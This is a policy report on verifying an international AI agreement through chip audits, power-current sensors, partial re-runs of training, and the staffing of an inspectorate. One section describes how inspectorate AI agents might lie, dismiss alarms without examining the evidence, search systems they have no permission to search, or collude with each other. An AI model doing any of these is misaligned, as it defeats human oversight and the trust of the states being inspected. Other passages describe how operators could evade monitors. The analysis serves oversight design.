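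The agreement should also forbid states from interfering with satellites or hiding sites from them. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, all ten clauses against interfering with such national monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral agreements. A multilateral AI agreement that included them would have no precedent among those treaties.

For smaller sites, the best evidence may come from people. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three depend on instruments: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, so states could start them soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal staff.

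### Re-running part of the work

If an operator enriches uranium to 60% while nobody is watching, inspectors can still measure the enrichment months later. A chip keeps no comparable trace of the computations it ran last month, so after a gap in the surveillance record, inspectors could recount every chip and still not know whether the operator had used them to train a forbidden model. An AI inspectorate would therefore need a record with fewer gaps than the IAEA needs.

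Data centres have an advantage here, since they already log what their machines do. But the operator writes these logs and could falsify them, like an account book at a nuclear plant. One proposed check is to repeat part of the work:

1. The developer declares the program, the training data and the initial settings of the model. During training it saves regular snapshots of the model.
2. It condenses each snapshot into a short number, as an IAEA camera does with a picture before signing it, and sends the number to the inspectorate at once. If the developer later changes the snapshot, the number no longer matches.
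3. The inspectorate picks some stretches of training at random. A separate computer that both sides trust starts from the snapshot before each stretch and repeats the calculation.
4. If the result differs from the next snapshot by more than an agreed tolerance, people investigate.

The rule of three from surveillance review applies here too. If 1% of the stretches in a training run are false, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a run of 10,000 stretches, this adds 3% to the computation. A computer could do nearly all of this work, apart from investigating mismatches.

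The tolerance is necessary because machines can round differently and add numbers in different orders, so the same calculation can give slightly different results. A cheater may try to hide changes within this tolerance. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial re-run is an open problem.

Even a perfect re-run proves only that the declared work took place. To find undeclared work on the same chips, Baker and colleagues would add up the declared computing and compare it with an independent estimate of the total. Suppose a data centre did an estimated 95 units of work in a month, based on power-meter readings, but the declared jobs account for only 70. The operator would have to explain the other 25. It might say that inefficient code wasted a quarter of the chips' time, which is common enough to be credible. The inspectorate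 would therefore need to know how efficiently each job ought to run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

Records of network traffic could reduce the uncertainty. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so devices on the cables between them could record what each chip sends and receives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster as raw evidence of its use. The proposal relies on other methods to judge whether the work was allowed and to find undeclared data centres.

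These records would contain trade secrets and perhaps personal data. The IAEA handles a similar problem with its cameras by using signatures and encryption, but its inspectors are allowed to see the decrypted pictures. A developer would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read its code or copy its model. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that a small computer, which both sides have physically secured, could analyse the records and release only the result. Specialists would first have to do a good deal of work to assure both sides that this computer leaks nothing and can't be made to give a false answer.

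### A sensor on the power cable

An inspectorate might also detect forbidden training without reading any code. Most AI models run on chips called GPUs, which draw electric current differently during training than during ordinary use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this by recording 23.4 hours of current with a coil clamped to the power cable of one GPU, an Nvidia H200.

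Earlier experiments used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%. Detection was much worse for some ways of disguising training that were not in the examples. In the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari's system, detection fell to 43%.

Kimpson instead trained software only on the work the operator had declared, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The software scored each five-second stretch of current by how much it differed from the declared work, and flagged stretches with high scores. In continuous use, it raised an alarm when three of five successive stretches were flagged. It needed no examples of AI training, so it didn't depend on anyone predicting the operator's tricks.

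Kimpson then tried five ways of hiding training, such as alternating it with ordinary use or running both at once. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained hidden training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 periods in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false alarm rate is low for one chip, but a data centre with sensors on 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day if the rate stayed the same. The inspectorate could ignore isolated alarms, because large training runs use many chips at once. If a false alarm lasted ten seconds, about three of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, whereas a training run on 1,000 chips would set off 1,000 alarms. This works only if false alarms are unrelated to each other, but a software update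 could change the current in every chip on the same day.

A less obvious weakness is that an operator can corrupt the recordings of permitted work with which the method starts. The software sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of one set of these recordings would exceed it. If the operator secretly runs training during slightly more than 5% of that set, the threshold rises to the level of the training. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 of permitted work, the software missed one type of hidden training entirely. It raised no extra alarms to reveal the fault and still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

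The instrument can therefore run unattended only after someone has verified the baseline. At an enrichment plant, inspectors check the pipes before they rely on a monitor. In a data centre, they would have to control what the chips ran during the first recordings, perhaps by supplying the programs themselves, and do so again when the operator introduced a new kind of work.

Kimpson tested a single chip with a very small model and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. The results justify a trial in a real data centre, but they provide little evidence yet of how the method would perform against a government.

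### Reporting built into chips

A chip that recorded its own work could provide more detail than any sensor outside it. Baker and colleagues describe chips that start only with approved system software, keep protected logs of what they run, and pass the logs on for confidential analysis. Some of these security features are already common because they protect customers against hackers. Wasil and colleagues cite a commercial precedent from 2021, when Nvidia sold graphics chips that could detect whether they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

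Servers in known places could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and measuring how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but the chip can't make the signal travel faster. Measurements from several servers can narrow the location to a region, though usually not to a building.

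The weak point is again the secret key. If an engineer extracts it from the chip, a cheap device in the declared data centre can answer in the chip's place while the chip works elsewhere. An IAEA camera destroys its keys when someone opens the housing, but MIRI warns that current AI chips are not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker trying to extract the key. The owner also has physical access to the chip for years, often out of an inspector's sight.

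China may also suspect that an American chip contains a hidden switch or reports more information than it should, and the United States may suspect the same of a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among this layer's severe security problems and add that older, insecure chips might need replacing. Devices outside the chip are easier to add to existing data centres, and each side can examine them without taking apart a processor with billions of components.

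Hardware limits could reduce the need for monitoring. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so an agreement could restrict those connections or require chips that can run models but not train them. MIRI notes that chips now sold for running models would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined state might train on them anyway. A developer could also spread training over many small sites with slower connections, and improvements in this technique would weaken any limit based on site size or connection speed.

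### Testing the model itself

The parties may care more about what a model can do than about the size of its training run. They could agree, for example, that before releasing a model widely, a developer must test whether it helps people make biological weapons.

Software is well suited to checking that the model a developer trains is the same one it submits for testing and releases. The developer condenses the model's file into a short number, called a hash, and the inspectorate checks that the number is the same after training, during the tests and in the released product. If the developer submits a weaker model for the tests, the numbers won't match. MIRI suggests running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, although current chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a state.

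The tests themselves are much less certain. An instrument that measures uranium enrichment has a known margin of error, and laboratories can compare results on the same sample. Nobody can give a similar margin for a test of whether an AI model could help with a weapon. A low score may mean the model can't do it, or that the testers asked in the wrong way. MIRI says AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues distinguish between verifying that a model meets a limit and setting a limit that works. An inspectorate may confirm beyond doubt that a model scored below an agreed limit, and the limit may still fail to prevent the harm.

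People would therefore have to choose the tests, revise them and decide whether a borderline result was acceptable. AI systems could help by inventing new tests and trying many wordings of each question, though the parties would have to agree on which system to trust.

A model can also be copied, whether it passes or fails a check. Taking plutonium out of a storage pool leaves less in the pool, but a developer can copy a model and leave the original in place, so no seal would show that it had been copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer it in about 27 minutes.

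A copied model still needs chips to run. Serving millions of users takes a large data centre, which inspectors could find and supervise. Devices that record everything leaving a cluster might also reveal a two-terabyte transfer if the usual output is text. MIRI thinks that supervising every copy of a model might be feasible if developers can keep it secure in a small number of data centres. But a few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy for a cyberattack, and a model already published for download cannot be recalled. Copying therefore weakens rules on who may possess or use a model more than it weakens rules on large-scale training.

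### What earlier treaties suggest

States have accepted permanent monitoring before, usually from an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. In bilateral treaties, the parties' own inspectors did the verification 95% of the time, whereas 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties relied on an international institution.

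States have sometimes relied on people instead of automated systems to monitor each other continuously. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Remote monitoring may be more common under international inspectorates because of what they inspect, not because international control makes states more willing to accept cameras. These inspectorates often supervise civilian plants that run for decades, where fixed equipment is worth installing, while many bilateral treaties concern weapons that inspectors count on short visits. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it counts treaty provisions rather than measuring how well the monitoring worked. Still, it shows that remote monitoring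 by an international body is normal practice in arms control, which should make it easier to propose for data centres.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation for AI, separate from the IAEA. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual data would automatically trigger an inspection. No state would then have to accuse another, which governments have avoided doing when the suspect had a powerful ally. The false alarms in Kimpson's experiment show why the trigger should depend on several kinds of evidence, since states would soon stop cooperating if inspectors demanded entry after every software update.

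Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include human inspectors on site, while five include tamper-proof cameras and four include sensors or recording devices outside the chip.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but the terms they have made public do not provide for verification. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the U.S. description calls the technology "super intelligence".

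An incident channel is a modest start, since each side decides what to report. As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. IAEA safeguards likewise start from each state's own accounts of its nuclear material.

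Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

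The methods above could do little to verify that last commitment. A log may show the same entry whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved the computer's choice within a second, and neither army would let foreign inspectors into its command posts. A limit on large training runs would be far easier to check, but the two leaders have not announced one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

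The chip trade could give governments a reason to test verification before any treaty exists. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Baker and colleagues argue that if sellers could verify how customers use exported chips, governments could replace some broad bans with narrower rules and companies could sell more. Bessent said the H200, the type of chip in Kimpson's experiment, is the most advanced that China can buy under licence. A licence could require a current sensor and regular proof of location. But Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, and with those conditions they might prefer to wait for Chinese-made chips.

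## How many inspectors would an AI agreement still need?

An inspectorate that supervised 100 large data centres might need 20 to 100 field inspectors and about twice as many analysts, technicians and other staff. If it had to cover every site with a few thousand chips, or keep people on site all year, it could need thousands. No such inspectorate exists, so these figures combine IAEA ratios with assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

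### Starting from the nuclear ratio

In 2023, the IAEA spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field at more than 1,300 locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or roughly 11 days per location. If data centres took the same effort, 100 of them would need 1,100 field days a year, which 21 inspectors could provide. With the same proportion of support staff as the IAEA, the inspectorate would employ about 65 people.

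| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | 100 | Chosen for illustration |
| Field days per site each year | 11 | IAEA average for 2023 |
| Field days per inspector each year | 52 | IAEA field days in 2023, divided by about 275 inspectors |
| Total staff per inspector | 3.1 | 848 safeguards staff, divided by about 275 inspectors |

The average of 11 days covers university laboratories as well as reprocessing plants, and a data centre with 100,000 chips may need more attention than a laboratory. In 2009 the IAEA carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities, an average of almost four each. If two inspectors visited each AI site four times a year, for two days each time, a site would take 16 field days a year and 100 sites would need 31 inspectors.

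The first year would take more work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites an IAEA statement that a full stock check at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days. If the first inventory of each data centre also took ten inspectors that long, 100 sites would use 7,000 to 14,000 field days. The IAEA spends about 14,000 field days worldwide each year. An inspectorate could spread the work over several years or borrow staff from member states.

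### More sites or more visits

The next table shows how many field inspectors other choices would require, assuming that inspectors who travel spend 52 days a year in the field and those who live near a site spend 200.

| Inspection pattern | Field days per site | 100 sites | 500 sites | 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA average | 11 | 21 | 106 | 423 |
| Two inspectors for two days every month | 48 | 92 | 462 | 1,846 |
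| Two inspectors on site every day | 730 | 365 | 1,825 | 7,300 |

The number of sites to inspect depends mainly on how small a site the agreement covers. Only a few companies have the computing power for frontier AI (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025), but one company can own dozens of sites. The world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips would fill 100 sites of about 200,000 chips each, or 2,000 sites of about 10,000. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that even sites with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring, because a developer could link several of them for one large training run. At that size, the same chips would fill about 4,000 sites.

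States could reduce the number of buildings inspectors must visit by requiring owners to bring their chips together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities and small companies would have to move their chips or rent computing time.

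Under the same draft, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips at first, with fewer inspections expected once the chips contain tamper-resistant monitoring functions. If ongoing access meant two inspectors on site every day, 100 sites would need 365 people. Reliable chips might then allow the inspectorate to reduce inspections to the IAEA's average, which would require only 21 people.

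An AI inspectorate would also need staff to visit undeclared places. If it made 180 such visits a year, about as many as the IAEA made under complementary access in 2018, and sent two inspectors for three days each time, it would need another 21 inspectors. That would double the staff in the first estimate, and automating the work at declared sites would not reduce the number needed for these visits.

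### Why counting chips is cheap

Inspectors can detect a large theft by checking a small random sample. The IAEA chooses a sample size that gives inspectors a set chance of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to add up to a significant quantity. Krieger and Burr explain this method in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

For a data centre, let *N* be the number of chips the operator declares, *D* the number missing and *n* the number of positions inspectors check. Each gap has a probability of 1 − *n*/*N* of lying outside the sample, so the probability that all the gaps do is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ. Setting this equal to β, the accepted risk of finding nothing, and solving for *n* gives the standard formula:

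*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing and inspectors accept a 10% risk of finding nothing, they need to check about 230. If one inspector can check ten chips an hour, which is a guess, the work would take 23 hours, or about three working days. Four such checks a year would take 12 days, close to the IAEA's average for a nuclear site.

If only 100 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check almost 2,300. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in nine to ten months. Diversion on this scale is plausible, since the US think tank CNAS (2023) estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried.

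A state could not defeat the sampling by taking a few chips from each of many sites. If it took ten chips from each of 100 sites that held 100,000 apiece, and inspectors checked 230 at every site, they would still have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. On average, though, they would find only two or three missing across all the sites, probably at different ones. Someone would have to decide whether these were bookkeeping errors or signs of an organised diversion.

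The IAEA's sampling plans also assume that all the items in a group contain the same amount of nuclear material (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*). Chips of one model fit this assumption better than drums of scrap do. Inspectors would have to sample each model separately. Otherwise, an operator could remove the fastest chips and leave thousands of old ones, and a sample made up mostly of old chips might miss the loss.

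Checking that a chip still works as declared takes longer than finding it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes chips that record traces of their own activity. An inspector would check a chip's serial number, read its record and look for physical tampering. With ten million chips in the world, inspectors would have to sample about 77,000 a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run of around 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

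If each inspector checked ten chips an hour, 19 inspectors could check 77,000 chips. If searching each chip for tampering took two hours, the same work would require about 370 inspectors. According to the paper, a bureaucracy similar in size to the IAEA should be enough for runs of this size or larger. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, and lowering the limit tenfold requires about ten times as many samples.

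Operators could also send the selected chips to a neutral inspection site, which may suit those who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. A video tour directed by an inspector would be cheaper still, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says an operator could fake one, for instance with AI-generated video. It describes in-person visits as effective but too expensive for routine use, and proposes reserving them for high-risk exports.

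### What remains after software takes over review

If review takes a share *p* of all effort, and software removes a fraction *r* of that review, the remaining effort is 1 − *pr*. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.98, about 80% remains, so an inspectorate of 65 people would still need 52. Even perfect software could not reduce the effort below 80%, because it would not affect travelling, counting, repairs and interviews.

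Euratom's review tool discarded 98% of events, but the saving in working hours could be smaller because the 11 events that remained may have taken the longest to examine. If those 11 took 80% of the original effort and inspectors also spot-checked a tenth of the discarded events, about 82% of the effort would remain. If training and testing the software took another 5%, the inspectorate would save only 13%.

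The 20% share for review is an assumption, and the true share must vary widely between plants. At a plant where a month of video takes three days to review, in line with the heavier workloads that Thomas and colleagues report, review takes 36 days a year, over three times the average fieldwork per location.

Review would probably take up a larger share of an AI inspectorate's effort than of the IAEA's, because much of the evidence would be digital: activity logs, network records, current measurements and the results of repeated calculations. If review made up half of all effort, software that removed 98% of review work would leave 51% of the total. If review made up 80%, the same software would leave 22%. An organisation with 21 field inspectors and 84 reviewers would shrink from 105 people to about 23, nearly all of them field inspectors.

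However, a comparison with manual review overstates the number of jobs saved, because such an inspectorate would never have employed all those reviewers. In the earlier example, sensors in a data centre with 10,000 chips raised 27,000 false alarms a day. Dismissing them by hand, at ten minutes each, would occupy more than 500 people, and states could not afford this kind of monitoring without software.

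### Could AI agents make the judgements too?

Review software leaves people to work out what a flagged event means. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, could help with this. After an alarm, it might read the operator's logs, request a missing file, compare the power readings and draft an explanation. If judgement takes a share *q* of all effort and agents remove a fraction *s* of it, the remaining effort falls to 1 − *pr* − *qs*. With half the effort in review, a fifth in judgement and agents doing half the judging, about 41% would remain.

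Setting *s* to one half is only a guess, since no AI inspectorate exists. Scher and colleagues point to AI systems' growing ability to complete long tasks and to claims by some large technology companies that AI writes a substantial share of their code.

Coding skill would help AI agents reconstruct a suspicious training run. But their conclusions about what the operator intended would be harder to check than a program, which people can test by running it.

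Agents might also break the inspectorate's own rules. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI models tended to lie to users and to exploit unintended ways of completing a task, despite their developers' best efforts. If developers trained a reviewing agent to resolve as many alarms as possible, it might dismiss them without examining the evidence.

An inspectorate's AI agents would handle the secrets of rival states. If one entered a system it had no permission to search, the state being inspected could expel the inspectorate, even if the agent had found a real violation. Having several agents check each other's work would add little assurance if they could communicate, or if they were copies of one model prone to the same mistakes.

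The inspectorate could limit the harm an agent could do by giving it read-only copies of the records on a computer with no outside connection. People would still have to check its conclusions, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale.

Sampling would also reduce the number of people needed. If agents resolved 100,000 alarms a month and people re-examined 1% of them at 20 minutes each, the checks would take about 333 hours, the work of two or three people. But a random sample might miss the few cases that matter most, so people should also examine every case in which an agent clears a large discrepancy. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. The reviewers would therefore need enough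 experience to judge the agents' decisions and the power to reopen cases.

### Whose model would review whose data?

The companies that build the most capable AI models would be among those under inspection. China would have reason to distrust an American model that read its training logs, and the United States would distrust a Chinese one. The model might leak secrets, or its maker might have trained it to overlook certain violations.

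Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a model as a trusted third party. The two sides agree in advance on the model, the exact question, the form of the data and the permitted answers. In an inspection, the question might be whether a log contains undeclared training, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the only permitted answers. The model would process the full log, but the inspectorate would receive only its one-word answer. The model must retain nothing from one case to the next.

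Shumailov and colleagues consider the necessary properties "only partially achievable" at present. The secure modes of chips such as the H100 do not ensure that a model keeps no memory of earlier data, so operators may have to switch the machine off and on between cases. In practice, both sides can fully check what is running only if the model and its software are open to inspection. But an operator could then run the same model privately and alter a false log until the model accepted it. The parties could make this harder by choosing the reviewing model at random from an agreed set after the operator has committed to its records.

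*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops a similar design, which runs models in secure hardware and gives several parties tamper-resistant evidence of the computation. This evidence can show that the agreed model answered the agreed question, but not that the answer was right. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI evaluator would be very useful but would depend on favourable developments in AI technology.

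A one-word answer from the model would also do little to help a state accused of cheating defend itself. The state would want to know which part of the log the model had flagged, and the inspectorate would need people whom both sides allowed to examine the log.

### Who would take the job?

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI inspectors would, because AI companies would try to hire the people who inspect them.

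Matching the lower end of industry pay would be affordable. One hundred inspectors would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each, compared with $13 million at $130,000. The chips in a single 100,000-chip data centre cost about $3 billion at the H100 price Scher and colleagues give. But governments that have held the IAEA's budget to zero real growth for decades might refuse to pay international officials that much.

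The inspectorate could limit the cost by paying industry rates only where it needs rare skills. Trained technicians can count chips, check seals and install sensors. If 20 of the 100 inspectors earned $500,000 a year and the others $130,000, salaries would total about $20 million. The 20 specialists would test the review software, examine suspicious training runs and argue with the operator's engineers.

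Keeping inspectors may be harder than hiring them. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes a brain drain. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 100 would have to replace at least 14 people a year. A longer limit would preserve experience, although knowledge of AI systems goes out of date quickly. Inspectors who hoped to join an AI company later might hesitate to accuse it, so the inspectorate would probably need to require a waiting period between the two jobs, and would have to pay for it.

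### Train people now, or wait for the software?

The argument for waiting is that AI may soon do most of this work. States have not agreed on any limits to verify, and people who train today might learn procedures that become obsolete before an agreement takes effect. If AI agents keep improving, an inspectorate founded in several years might need only a small field team and a few specialists.

But an agreement could also come before the software is ready, and it would then depend most on people. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods they examined to need years of research, while inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They add that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around checks based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International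 AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about the technology, but still estimates that data centre verification will take a few years of serious effort.

At the IAEA's recent rate of 11 new inspectors a year, training 100 would take nine years. An AI inspectorate could run larger classes, but it would first need instructors with experience of inspecting data centres.

Employing 100 trainees for two years at $130,000 a year each would cost $26 million. If software then made them unnecessary, states would have wasted most of that money. If states signed an agreement with nobody trained, they would have to wait at least six months for inspectors to complete a course like the IAEA's, and a developer could complete several large training runs in that time. That delay would be much worse than the wasted money, so it makes sense to train a core group early. That group should learn to inspect chips,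 preserve evidence, interview staff and test review software. The inspectorate could wait to hire log reviewers until it knew what the software could do.

Governments and companies could begin trial inspections without a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a phase of trial audits at only the largest data-centre clusters, in which inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends that companies practise physical inspections with non-profits and governments, partly to improve cost estimates. Such trials would show whether checking a chip takes six minutes or two hours. At two hours, that task would need twenty times as many inspectors.
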